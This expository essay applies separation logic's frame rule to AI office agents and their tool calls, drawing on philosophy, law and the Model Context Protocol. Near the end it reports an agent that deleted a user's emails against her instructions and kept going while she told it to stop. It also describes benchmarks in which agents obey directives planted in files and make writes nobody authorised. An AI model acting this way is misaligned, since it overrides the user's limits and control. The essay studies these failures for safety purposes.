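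Some systems remove small errors instead of letting them add up. Computer circuits represent 0 and 1 by ranges of voltage, and each circuit that relays a signal pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards the middle of its range. Main memory similarly refreshes the charge in each cell many times a second. An exact frame rule can therefore hold for machines whose parts all affect one another slightly. In a Rowhammer attack, however, disturbances to a cell's charge add up between refreshes until the charge crosses the threshold between 0 and 1, and the next refresh then restores the wrong value.

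A room with its own thermostat also corrects errors. If 100 nearby heaters would otherwise warm the room by 4 degrees, the thermostat turns down the room's radiator and the temperature stays at 20 degrees. An assertion about the room's temperature remains true, but one about how much fuel its radiator uses doesn't.

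## Relations, rules and other people's reactions

Heat, sound and infection have to travel, and can't do so faster than light, but some of the changes that matter most to people don't travel at all.

### Widows and fridgeons

When Socrates died in an Athenian prison in 399 BC, his wife Xanthippe immediately became a widow, however far away she was. No news, or even light, from the prison had to reach her first, and nothing in her body or her surroundings had to change.

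Philosophers call this a Cambridge change. Francescotti (1999) explains in *Mere Cambridge Properties* that, under the "Cambridge criterion", an object has changed if it has gained or lost any property at all. Peter Geach objected in 1969 that this criterion counts too much as change. If young Theaetetus outgrows Socrates, Socrates becomes shorter than Theaetetus, although only Theaetetus has really changed. Socrates undergoes a "mere" Cambridge change.

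A footprint that includes only the objects an action is performed on misses changes in their relations to other objects. When the jailer hands Socrates the hemlock and Socrates dies, Xanthippe becomes a widow, although the jailer acted on Socrates and not on her. Placing her in the frame would wrongly imply that everything true of her before his death stays true.

Separation logic avoids the mistake because its footprints consist of parts of a state, and a fact about one person may need several parts. Let cell s record whether Socrates is alive, and let cell x contain the address of the record of Xanthippe's husband, which is s. The execution c satisfies {s ↦ alive} c {s ↦ dead}. The frame rule lets us add x ↦ s to both conditions, since the man she married is still Socrates. But "Xanthippe has a living husband" means x ↦ s * s ↦ alive, which describes both cells. It can't be part of the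 frame, because s is in the execution's footprint. The frame rule is still sound, and the mistake is to assume that whatever we say about Xanthippe concerns only her part of the state.

Jerry Fodor invented a more extreme case, which Lormand (1998) describes in *Frame Problem*. A particle is a "fridgeon" if and only if Fodor's refrigerator is on, so he "changes" every particle in the universe by unplugging it. Fodor wanted to know how a thinker can avoid such concepts. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote his description of the task as formalizing the distinction between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones". Lormand reports that AI researchers, including Drew McDermott and Pat Hayes, protested that this had no connection with the original frame problem. The example doesn't threaten the frame rule either, because "this particle is a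 fridgeon" is really a claim about the refrigerator, and each particle's mass, charge and position can still be in the frame when Fodor unplugs the refrigerator.

If all relational changes were this inconsequential, we could ignore them and keep drawing footprints around objects. Paul Helm's position would allow that. According to First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events*, Helm argued that merely Cambridge events are not events and so can't depend on anything. He was answering Jaegwon Kim, who held that Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates's death even though the death doesn't cause it. There is good reason to hope Helm is right. As First Things' *Changing past and realism* also mentions, everything is related to everything else, so if relational changes are real, a change in anything is a change in everything. Every action's footprint would then be the whole universe.

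But becoming a widow can give someone the right to inherit, claim a pension and marry again, whereas a particle's becoming a fridgeon gives nobody any rights. In *Cambridge changes revisited*, Weberman argues against Geach that some relational changes are genuine, and his examples include social phenomena. One example, retold in First Things, is a dollar bill that the Treasury withdraws from circulation while it is lying in a drawer. The paper is unchanged, but the bill's use and value have changed far more than if someone had torn off a corner.

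Some relational changes have effects because somebody notices them, and those effects spread like any other news. Francescotti shows that even a merely Cambridge property can have effects this way. A pilot who sees Jack and a burning barn at the same time comes to believe that Jack is half a mile east of the barn, partly because he is. Legal consequences, however, often don't depend on anyone noticing. A pension office may owe Xanthippe money from the day of Socrates's death, even if it hears about the death a month later. If she remarries the day after he dies, the marriage can be valid even if nobody at the wedding knows he is dead. Before his death, the same ceremony would have been bigamous. The wedding's result therefore depends on Socrates's part of the state as well as hers, so its footprint must include both.

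Another response to the problem is that the death and the widowing are one event under two descriptions, as *Is the death of Socrates the cause of Xanthippe's becoming a widow* argues. A footprint that includes the death then also includes the widowing. But the pension office still needs the second description to know whom to pay, so a specification that gives only the first is not enough.

Widows differ from fridgeons because people have rules about widows. Nothing in physics or in the form of the definitions separates the two. If a government started to tax fridgeons, unplugging the refrigerator would have serious consequences.

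The philosopher John Searle used the term "institutional facts" for facts that exist only because people accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of paper count as money, and certain words count as a marriage vow. Because these rules are general, one act can change the status of many people it doesn't name. On 21 January 1977, President Jimmy Carter signed a proclamation that pardoned nearly everyone who had broken the US draft law between August 1964 and March 1973. A draft evader asleep in Toronto stopped being liable to prosecution without anything happening in Toronto.

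An office agent can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it marks Friday as a company holiday in the shared calendar. The entry for the planning meeting is unchanged, so planning ↦ Friday 10 am is still true. But the meeting no longer falls on a working day, and the company may owe extra pay to anyone who attends.

The best argument for a usable boundary is that institutional rules, unlike relations in general, are mostly written down. Someone who knows the rules can treat each status as shorthand for the facts it depends on, much as Lin's program worked out a box's location from its truck's location. Every status whose definition mentions nothing that the action changed can then go in the frame. Socrates's death affects who is a widow, an heir or an executor, but not who owns the house next door.

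This works well inside one organisation or one body of law, but it assumes the list of rules is complete, and people add private rules whenever they sign a contract. An agent that cancels an old standing payment for a customer may not know that the payment kept her life insurance in force. Leaving "insured" out of the vocabulary would simplify the specification, but the customer would still lose her cover.

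### A budget that two agents share

A budget limit is a different kind of problem, because two agents can each stay within it according to their own records and still exceed it together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example with a $100,000 budget. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each sees only its own part of the state. If both buy, they spend $105,000.

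Let cells a and b record what each agent has spent, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two purchases:

{a ↦ 0} c₁ {a ↦ 45,000}

{b ↦ 0} c₂ {b ↦ 60,000}.

Both triples are true and the footprints are separate, so the rule for programs that run at the same time gives

{a ↦ 0 * b ↦ 0} c₁ ‖ c₂ {a ↦ 45,000 * b ↦ 60,000}.

This conclusion is correct, and adding the two numbers shows that the agents have broken the limit. The logic does not allow us to add "a and b total at most 100,000" as a frame to either purchase. That claim is about both cells, so a frame containing it would have to include cell a, which agent A already owns, and no state satisfies the resulting precondition. The overspending comes from inferring, outside the logic, that the limit must still hold because it held before and neither agent exceeded it.

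Sterling calls this failure write skew, a term that Berenson and colleagues introduced for databases. In the usual database version, each transaction does check the whole balance, but before the other has recorded its spending. A database that tests only whether two transactions write to the same record will allow both. Separation logic would not treat them as separate, because if A reads b to check the balance, then b is in A's footprint and B can't write to it at the same time.

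As a remedy, Sterling proposes that agents should only suggest changes. A "meta-agent" sees the whole state and is the only component that can change it. Despite its name, it applies a fixed checklist, refusing any proposal that would break a stated rule and logging the reason. Sterling proves that the stated rules then always hold, even if the agents produce nonsense or an attacker has manipulated them. The proof concerns the design, and Sterling still recommends a separate monitoring layer because real software has bugs. If B's proposal arrives first, B spends $60,000 and A gets a refusal. The spending limit holds, but A's result depends on what B has done. A specification that is true whatever B does can guarantee only that A either buys or receives a refusal, much as a specification of malloc has to allow for it returning null.

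Dividing the budget removes this dependence. Let credit(n) stand for the right to spend n dollars, in the same way that programs could own the right to allocate cells. The specification of A's purchase is then

{a ↦ 0 * credit(45,000)} c₁ {a ↦ 45,000}.

Both purchases are now local, and each agent can tell from its own share whether it can buy. The shares can't add up to more than $100,000, so no one has to monitor the total. But the two purchases together need $105,000 of credit, so at least one must fail.

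| A's share | B's share | Can A spend $45,000? | Can B spend $60,000? | Money left unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes | No | $55,000 |
| $42,000 | $58,000 | No | No | $100,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | No | Yes | $40,000 |

In the first and third rows, any arrangement that respects the limit has to block one purchase, so the division isn't at fault. The second row shows a real drawback of the division. If A's share is more than $40,000 but less than $45,000, neither agent can buy anything, whereas the meta-agent would have allowed whichever purchase came first.

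Division works here because the limit applies to a sum. A hospital's rule that at least one doctor must be on call can't be divided this way, because there is only one duty. If two doctors each see that the other is on call, both may sign off for the night, leaving nobody on call. To prevent this, one doctor can own the duty, and must then stay on call until somebody else takes it over.

A boundary is therefore available for limits that somebody has stated. Sterling suggests deriving the rules from an organisation's written policies and listing which parts of the state each rule refers to. Agents whose work touches none of those parts can act independently, while the others need shares or a meta-agent.

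The guarantee doesn't cover badly written rules, which the system enforces as they stand, or limits that nobody has written down. Suppose ten agents work for different departments of a company, and each sends the same customer a polite payment reminder on the same morning. Each agent's records show one reasonable message, but the customer has received ten. The company probably has no rule against this, because nobody expected ten departments to write at once.

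### What other people do next

Most of an office agent's work is meant for people to read, and people respond. Suppose it circulates a draft budget, and a colleague resigns after seeing that her project will lose its funding. This effect does travel, since she has to read the draft first, but a person doesn't weaken a disturbance as a wall weakens sound. She is detector-like in Elga's sense, so a small input, such as one line in a table, can change what she does for years. She might also have reacted differently and stayed. Deleting the draft that afternoon would not undo her having read it.

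A footprint that included every reaction, and every reaction to those, would never end. Lawyers have long faced this problem in deciding how far a person's responsibility for harm extends. *Causation in the Law* (2005), Tony Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. Without the doctor's failure the victim would have lived, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder, which lawyers would call too remote a consequence.

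According to *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in the English-speaking world usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If it wouldn't have, they ask whether the act was also the "proximate" cause. At this second step, a later human act can break the chain of causation. Moore says that for this to happen, the later person must, among other things, act without coercion, independently of any motive the defendant supplied, and with fault more serious than carelessness.

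H. L. A. Hart and Honoré gave the best-known version of the idea in *Causation in the Law*, which requires the later act to be "free, deliberate, and informed". The House of Lords relied on it in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man had supplied a drug user with a syringe of heroin. The user injected himself and died. The Lords held that the supplier had not caused the injection, since the user had chosen it.

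If we applied this boundary to agents, the colleague's resignation would fall outside the draft budget's footprint, because she made a free and informed choice. That may be right for deciding who is responsible for her leaving. But a prediction of what circulating the draft will change should include the resignation, because she would not have left otherwise.

Honoré's entry explains the difference by distinguishing several uses of "cause", including predicting what will happen under given conditions and deciding how far somebody is responsible. The frame rule is for prediction, since it is used to work out which facts will still hold afterwards. The doctrine of intervening acts concerns responsibility, and Honoré notes that the "breaks" in the chain are not physical gaps in the course of events. The lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended the doctrine, also denied that it was a scientific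 theory. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), he thought it obvious that human behaviour can be studied as the effect of causes.

The case law supports this reading, because the limit of responsibility can change even when the chain of events is the same. Moore reports the common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. So if two people send identical letters with identical results, a court may hold the one who intended the harm responsible for more of it. Responsibility can also extend further than causation. Honoré points out that an employer may have to pay for what an employee did, although the employer caused none of it.

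A case in *Novus Actus and Beyond* shows that agreeing on the facts may not settle who caused a death. A woman named Wallace poured acid over a former lover. He survived in constant pain, and much later doctors in Belgium ended his life at his request, after confirming that he was of sound mind. The trial judge ruled that Wallace had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the question to a jury, which did not convict her of murder. The dispute was over whether his decision, or the doctors', should count as breaking the chain from her attack to his death. The formula gives little help with such cases. By its terms, a stabbing victim who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds has also chosen freely, but an English court held the attacker responsible when such a victim died.

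Still, there are two arguments for the legal boundary. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains Hart and Honoré's claim that courts take their causal principles from ordinary judgments. If they do, an employee and her colleagues already agree, in most cases, on what the agent did and what other people did afterwards. Honoré adds that people need some such limit to have achievements of their own. Without it, a student's examination result would belong just as much to her parents, her teachers and whoever paid her grant. A company deciding which outcomes to review after an agent's run could reasonably start with this boundary.

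For prediction, the frame rule has a sharper boundary, because a triple describes only the state in which the command finishes. If the command is a single call that delivers a message, it finishes when the message is in the inbox, and the colleague's reaction is a separate, later command. "Her calendar is unchanged" can be true at that point and false an hour later. But if the command is a whole agent run, it may last for hours. Replies then arrive before it finishes, especially if other agents send them, and the reactions become part of the command whose footprint we wanted to bound.

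Under another legal theory, which the physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed in 1886, an act causes an outcome only if it significantly raises the outcome's probability. This test can cover effects that occur after the command ends, without requiring predictions of individual choices. In Honoré's example, somebody wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes. She would have lived without the delay, but on the information available at the time, the delay hardly affected her chance of dying in a crash. Similarly, moving a rock on the Moon left Elga's device with the same 50 per cent chance of beeping.

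This suggests that the frame should include the probabilities of reactions, but not the reactions themselves. If about 2 per cent of customers normally complain about an invoice, a company can test whether an agent's new wording keeps the rate near 2 per cent, even though it can't foresee which customers will complain. The test is informative only while customers decide more or less independently, because one complaint may lead to a thousand others once customers discuss the invoice online.

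A boundary based on probability tracks whether an action changes the chance of an outcome, while the doctrine of intervening acts doesn't describe anything the action changes or leaves alone. The two can give different results. Honoré imagines someone who blocks a footpath, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal, where a passer-by throws him in. Most people would blame only the passer-by, but if such attacks tend to happen on that route, blocking the path raised the walker's risk.

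The probabilities also depend on what information we count, and Honoré regards that choice as a matter of policy. Suppose an agent moves an employee to a later flight while her inbox contains an unread warning about that plane's engine. Her risk is unchanged if we count only what the agent had read, but higher if we count the whole inbox.

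## What a networked tool call declares about its reach

Most of the tools an office agent uses run on someone else's computers. To move the budget review, the agent sends a request to the company that runs the calendar, and that company's software changes the entry. Reynolds could prove his commands local because he had defined them himself. An employer that has never seen the calendar's code can't do the same, so most of what it knows about a tool call's footprint comes from what the provider declares.

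### Four hints

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A server program offers the tools, and a client inside the application that runs the agent calls them. The server sends the client a list with each tool's name, description and arguments. Since March 2025, the server may also attach four hints to each tool, each true or false. The protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines the hints and gives the value a client should assume if one is missing.

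| Hint | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, instead of only adding things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool can interact with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities | True |

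A tool without hints therefore counts as one that may destroy data, may do further damage if the client calls it twice, and may reach entities nobody has listed.

Of the four, openWorldHint comes closest to describing a footprint. In the example that the Model Context Protocol gives, the world of a web search tool is open and that of a memory tool, where an agent keeps notes, is closed. If the hints are accurate, a reasoner can use them to choose a frame:

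- A read-only tool changes no data in any system, so every fact about data can go in the frame.
- If a tool can write but its world is closed, everything outside that world can go in the frame.
- If a tool can write and its world is open, the hints guarantee no frame at all. A tool without hints falls under this case.

A tool that only adds things also preserves some facts about the domain it acts on. After the agent adds a calendar entry, the planning meeting is still on Friday at ten, but Friday at eleven may no longer be free.

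These frames cover only what a call changes. A read-only web search doesn't change the web, but its result depends on what strangers have published, so it fails the other half of locality. In a post of March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol single out openWorldHint for this reason. The other hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call, but openWorldHint also matters after the call, because text from outside may contain instructions an attacker has planted for the agent.

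### Whose word, and which boundary

Nothing prevents a server from declaring a tool read-only and deleting the user's files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers compromised, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to consider hints untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each client decides which servers to trust. According to the March 2026 post, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

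The maintainers also distinguish hints from contracts. A hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong, for instance when the mistake only causes an unnecessary warning. If a safeguard works only when the declaration is true, they want something to enforce it, such as network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment where a program can reach only what its operator has put there). The frame rule needs an enforced declaration, because a single tool that writes outside its declared world makes the rule's conclusion false.

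Even an honest developer may not know how to set a server's openWorldHint, because they don't know which boundary the user cares about. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that the meaning of "external" varies with the server's location. The boundary may be the edge of a company's network or the edge of a single computer. A company's shared calendar is external for a server on an employee's laptop and may be internal for one in the company's data centre, although the calls and their effects are the same. As with "add 3" and "multiply by 3", whether a call is local depends on what we choose to count as separate.

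Each tool also has a single set of hints that applies to all its calls. Moving a private reminder and moving a meeting with 200 guests use the same calendar tool, so they have the same four hints. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol is considering annotations that could change from one call to the next, but it can only make recommendations. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the July 2026 revision, and the Model Context Protocol blog gives March 2027 as the target for the next revision.

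### What servers declare in practice

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how often servers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they asked all 9,234 remote servers in the protocol's official registry for their lists of tools, without calling any of the tools. About half listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

Of these tools, 26.0 per cent had no hints. That share is low because a single publisher supplied 45 per cent of the tools and had set all four hints on every one. Without this publisher, the share is 47.2 per cent. The publisher's template also accounts for most instances of the most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world), whose share falls from 39.9 to 7.3 per cent when the publisher's tools are excluded.

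Many of the hints that servers do set give a client no information. About 66 per cent of tools have a value for destructiveHint, but most of those are also marked read-only, and destructiveHint is relevant only for tools that can change something. Only 12.9 per cent of all tools have a destructiveHint that applies to them.

The census left out servers that run on the user's own computer, but a smaller survey covers them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random and managed to start 195, which offered 2,766 tools. Of those tools, 58.8 per cent had no hints, compared with 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. On every server that offered tools, either all of them had hints or none did. A missing hint is therefore weak evidence about the particular tool, because it probably means that the server's author never used hints.

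So for roughly half the tools outside that one publisher's collection, a client that follows the protocol's defaults can't put any state in the frame. Most of those tools are surely less dangerous than the defaults imply, but they declare nothing that would let the client infer this.

Even complete and accurate hints would leave most of the footprint unspecified. None of the four identifies a record, so a tool that can write in a closed world might change one calendar entry or all of them. Trofimov and Novikov list other facts a client may need that no hint can express: whether a call took effect, how to reverse it, whether the provider can delay it, whether it can be reordered with another call, and who will be able to see the result. A provider can put such information in a tool's description or arguments, but then every client has to interpret it separately for each tool.

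The first item on that list, whether the call took effect, matters whenever a connection fails. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the reply never arrives. Under the July 2026 revision, a broken connection loses the request, and the client has to send it again as a new request. If the first payment went through, the company may pay twice. If the payment failed but the agent assumes it succeeded, the invoice stays unpaid. If the agent asks for a refund, it may receive money it never spent. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no client program can avoid all these errors and still finish the job unless the provider offers a way to find out what happened or to repeat the request safely. An idempotentHint marks repetition as safe, but it doesn't supply a key that would let the provider recognise two requests as the same payment. As with malloc, a specification that covers every run has to allow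 both outcomes, but here the caller may not learn which one occurred.

### An offer that someone withdraws

Programs that run agents often undo a completed step by compensation, a second action that reverses the first, such as a refund after a payment. Trofimov and Novikov describe eight ways in which a series of calls can leave the world in a state nobody intended, even though each call succeeded or failed as its provider designed. In one, which they call phantom compensation, an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal succeeds but does not undo what the supplier did.

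Let cell o contain the agent's current offer, and let cell s record whether the supplier has ordered steel to fill it. The two calls satisfy

{o ↦ none} send {o ↦ 500 brackets}

{o ↦ 500 brackets} withdraw {o ↦ none}.

Run in sequence, they leave o as it was. It is tempting to add s as a frame and conclude

{o ↦ none * s ↦ no steel} send; withdraw {o ↦ none * s ↦ no steel}.

This is false if the supplier read the offer before the agent withdrew it, and the supplier then bought the steel, even though neither call wrote to s. The supplier is a third program that runs alongside the two calls and reads o, so it was a mistake to treat it as passive memory. The rule for programs that run at the same time requires separate footprints, but the agent writes o and the supplier reads it, so o belongs to both footprints and the logic never permitted the conclusion. The agent's own records don't reveal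 the problem, since they show only that an offer was made and withdrawn, with nothing outstanding.

In another of the eight patterns, a second branch of the agent's own work relies on a booking that the first branch later cancels. The program that runs the agent started both branches, so it can track the dependency and delay the second until the first is final. It has no such control over a supplier, who may have no contract with the agent's operator, and no compensating action by the agent will return the steel. None of the six systems for running agents that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed controls reactions of this kind.

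They don't claim that their catalogue of eight is complete. They can count the failures that arise when a program doesn't know whether a call took effect, because the program can repeat the call, carry on as if it had succeeded, or compensate for it, and each choice produces one pattern of failure. They can't count outside reactions in the same way, because in an open world "an external actor can react in unbounded ways", so a single entry, phantom compensation, stands for all of them. For the same reason, a provider can't fully declare a tool's consequences. It can list every record that a call may change, but it can't list everything people will do once they have seen the change.

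Their remedy is to control who can see an effect before it is final. If the agent keeps the offer as a draft until its manager approves, the supplier has nothing to act on. Similarly, a hotel can hold a room and release it if the guest doesn't confirm. But some work consists of getting a reaction. An agent negotiating a price can't find out what the supplier will accept without letting the supplier see an offer.

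### Tools that declare what they read and write

A richer declaration can make a call's footprint explicit, at least inside a database. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld to train and test small language models. Its agent has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool declares a type of effect, whether repeating a call is harmless, and which resources it reads and writes. For example, update_event reads and writes event:{event_id}, where the call's argument fills in the braces, and find_events reads event:\*, where the wildcard stands for every event. If an argument isn't known in advance, a checker replaces it with the wildcard and treats the call as one that may touch any event.

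Let R(a) and W(a) be the resources that call a reads and writes. Two calls a and b conflict if one of them writes something the other reads or writes. They can change places, or run at the same time, if

W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) = ∅ and W(b) ∩ R(a) = ∅.

This is the condition for running programs side by side, with the allowance that both may read the same resource. Suppose the office agent makes these five calls:

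1. It lists all events, which reads event:\*.
2. It lists all events again.
3. It moves the budget review, which reads and writes event:review.
4. It marks a task as done, which writes task:7.
5. It lists all events once more and reports the new time.

The second call can be dropped, because nothing has written to any event since the first. The third and fourth can run at the same time, since an event and a task don't overlap. The fifth has to stay after the third, because event:\* includes event:review, and running the fifth earlier would return the old time.

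Kovalenko and Redchych's optimizer makes changes of this kind automatically. It also removes reads whose results go unused and merges repeated calls into one call that handles several items. It may merge writes, but it never deletes one or moves one past a point where the user has to confirm something. Because the declarations could be wrong, the optimizer runs the original and each rewrite from the same starting state, and keeps the rewrite only if it ends in the same state as the original without new errors. On the main test tasks, the deliberately wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls per task and the best plans averaged 2.11. The optimizer reduced every wasteful plan to the length of the best plan for the same task.

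The simulation also allows a direct test of the frame. After each run, a checker compares the final state with the goal, and the run fails if anything outside the goal has changed. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, changed unrelated items in 10 per cent of tasks when Kovalenko and Redchych tested it before any further training. This test is possible because EffectWorld's whole state fits in a small database that can be reset before every run. Kovalenko and Redchych also wrote both the tools and the declarations, so they did not have to deal with an untrusted server. The method should work for a company that runs its own tools and can test them on a copy of its data, but not for tools on someone else's untrusted server.

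(Accurate declarations don't guarantee that an agent heeds them when it chooses its calls. Adding them to the tool descriptions during training made only a small and statistically insignificant difference to how often a model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking in an online shop it had not seen before.)

### Sending an email

EffectWorld divides changes into writes, which can be corrected later, and destructive calls, which can't be taken back because they remove data, move money or reach other people. Kovalenko and Redchych draw this line "by consequence, not by mechanism". Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

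Under the Model Context Protocol's definitions, the same call could instead be labeled non-destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, and the maintainers advise server authors to set destructiveHint to false for operations that only add. A client that warns users only about destructive calls would then send the email without a warning. A server author who considers the consequences of sending would set the hint to true, and could defend that choice equally well. openWorldHint should be true in either case because the recipients are outside entities, but it would also be true for a web search.

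In EffectWorld, the declaration describes the call at two scales. Its list of resources covers what happens in the database and its label "destructive" covers what happens to people. Both are correct, but neither implies the other.

A call is local in the record if it meets the conditions for locality when the state is the provider's database. It is local in its consequences if it still meets them when the state also includes the people and programs that read the database. The last column of the table below shows where these two kinds of locality differ, because reversing a call restores the record but may not restore anything else.

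| Call | Change in the provider's record | What reversing the call doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Save a private draft | One new draft | Nothing, if nobody has opened it |
| Move a meeting | One changed entry | Plans that guests have already rearranged |
| Place a hold on a hotel room | One provisional booking | A traveller who found the hotel full and went elsewhere |
| Send an email | One new message | Whatever the recipients have learned or done |
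| Search the web | None | The privacy of the search terms |

The distinction affects what a checker like EffectWorld's can safely do. Suppose an agent sends a client a price and then a correction, and each call declares that it writes only its own new message. The two calls don't conflict, and the mailbox contains the same two messages whichever goes first. But a client who receives the correction first may take the wrong price as final. Running both orders in the simulation would not reveal this, because its state includes a mailbox but no client who reads it.

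### When the record is enough

For some purposes, only the record matters. A provider restoring a damaged entry from a backup needs to know which entries a call changed, but doesn't need to know what anyone did after reading them. The record is also all that matters when checking whether two agents editing different entries at the same time will overwrite each other's work.

Locality in the record is also enough if nobody reads the changed record before the question is settled. A private draft and a test copy of a database both meet this condition. If an email program waits ten minutes before sending each message, the user has that long while the message is still only a record.

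If programs are the only readers, a checker can trace a call's effects from one program to the next. Suppose an accounting program watches a folder and pays every invoice that appears in it, so a call that saves a file there can also cause a bank payment. If the program declares that it reads folder:\* and writes bank:\*, the checker can find this effect. It starts with the resources that the call writes, adds whatever any reader of those resources writes, and repeats until nothing new appears. The resulting set is often too large, because a program that could react usually doesn't, but if the declarations are complete and accurate, the call can't change anything outside the set.

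This procedure becomes difficult at the first human reader, because people don't declare what they write. The checker can stop there and list only records and automatic reactions. Or it can assume the person might change anything, as the Model Context Protocol does for a tool without hints, but then the frame excludes everything the person can reach.

A team of people reads the shared calendar. When the agent moves the budget review from two o'clock to three, locality in the record guarantees that the planning meeting is still listed for Friday at 10 am, and that a second agent can safely edit that entry at the same moment. But a colleague who sees the budget review's new time may still ask to move the planning meeting too.

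## Whether an agent behaves the same in a larger world

Before connecting an agent to its shared calendar, a company will probably try it on a test calendar with a few invented entries, while the real calendar may contain thousands. The company learns little from the test unless the agent does the same things on the real calendar, and the frame property would guarantee that it does.

Let the command c be the agent's whole run, from the instruction to the final answer. Let σ₀ be the test calendar, and suppose for simplicity that the real calendar is σ₀ plus some separate entries, σ₁. If c has the frame property and can't fault on σ₀, then c leaves σ₁ unchanged, and the presence of σ₁ can't produce new behaviour. A mistake that is impossible on the test calendar is therefore also impossible on the real one.

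Applying the frame property to agents built on language models extends the theory, and no theorem shows that these agents have the property.

### Possible outcomes and likely outcomes

Language models usually pick their output at random, with some outputs much more likely than others, so an agent may do different things on two identical calendars. The frame property is too crude for such an agent because it covers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose the agent deletes the budget review in one in a million runs on the test calendar and in half of its runs on the real one, which has more entries. The extra entries made no new outcome possible, but they made the deletion far more likely than the test suggested.

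A more useful version of the property limits probabilities, with one tolerance for each half of locality:

- The probability that the run changes σ₁ is at most ε.
- For any set E of outcomes on σ₀, the probability that the run on the larger state leaves σ₁ unchanged and ends in E on the rest is at most δ higher than the probability of E on σ₀ alone.

If the agent fails with probability f on the test calendar, it fails with probability at most f + δ + ε on the real one, where a run that stops with an error counts as a failure. If f is 1 per cent, δ is 2 per cent and ε is 0.5 per cent, the bound is 3.5 per cent.

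Runs on the test calendar measure f but not δ or ε. For example, 300 independent runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that f is below about 1 per cent. A tester also has to run the agent in larger worlds or find another reason to think that δ and ε are small.

### Which records are extra

The frame property covers only state outside the footprint, and much of what differs between a test and real use is inside it. The agent that moves the budget review reads all of Thursday's entries, so a test with three entries on Thursday doesn't cover a Thursday with eight. Friday's entries can be in the frame if the agent requests only Thursday's. If it requests the whole week, Friday's entries become part of the model's input and therefore of the footprint. The model's output determines what the agent requests, so nobody can be sure before the run whether the footprint will include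 Friday's entries.

The amount of text also matters, regardless of its content. A model can process only a limited amount at once, so when a run gets too long, the surrounding program may replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, blamed compaction for an agent's attempt to delete her email (quoted in Willison 2026). She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It then ran commands to delete emails while she messaged it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also presents the case as her report, so the explanation depends on her diagnosis being correct.

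Yue had asked the agent to go through the real inbox, so the extra messages in it were part of the task and not a frame around the toy inbox. But compaction depends on the length of the context, not on its relevance to the task. If the agent needed the entries for one Thursday and a calendar tool returned a whole year of them, they could push the employee's instruction out of the context in the same way.

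### Extra text that contains instructions

An experiment with agents that type commands on a computer comes closer to a direct test. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 existing tasks. They moved necessary information from the user's instruction to a place where the agent would come across it, such as a file, and put an irrelevant directive next to it. In one task, the user wants to recover records from a damaged database, and the directive is to save the operating system's kernel version in a new file. Afterwards, a program checked whether that file existed.

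In runs where the directive appeared, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored it 94 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 12 per cent. GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at using the helpful information, but it ignored the directive only 27 per cent of the time. Many agents did what the user wanted and also carried out the directive, so anyone who checked only the requested result would have missed the extra action.

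MiniMax M2.7 ignored 88 per cent of directives unrelated to the task, but only 50 per cent of those written to fit it. For such an agent, the probability of a stray action depends on how relevant the extra text looks, whereas in separation logic two parts of a state either overlap or don't.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary records, such as a colleague's dentist appointment, because the added text was an instruction to act. The directive was also inside the footprint, since it sat beside information that the agent needed. Shielding the agent from everything it reads doesn't solve the problem. On GPT-5.4 mini, one filter reduced the rate of obeying the directive from 65 to 3 per cent, but it also removed the helpful information, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36 to 1 per cent.

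### Writes that nobody authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents change office records they were not asked to change. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, a calendar and tickets (records of problems that staff are working on). Each task lists the writes that the request authorises. A program replays the agent's successful writes on the initial state, checks whether the task is complete, and counts every write that isn't on the list, except marking a message as read after handling it.

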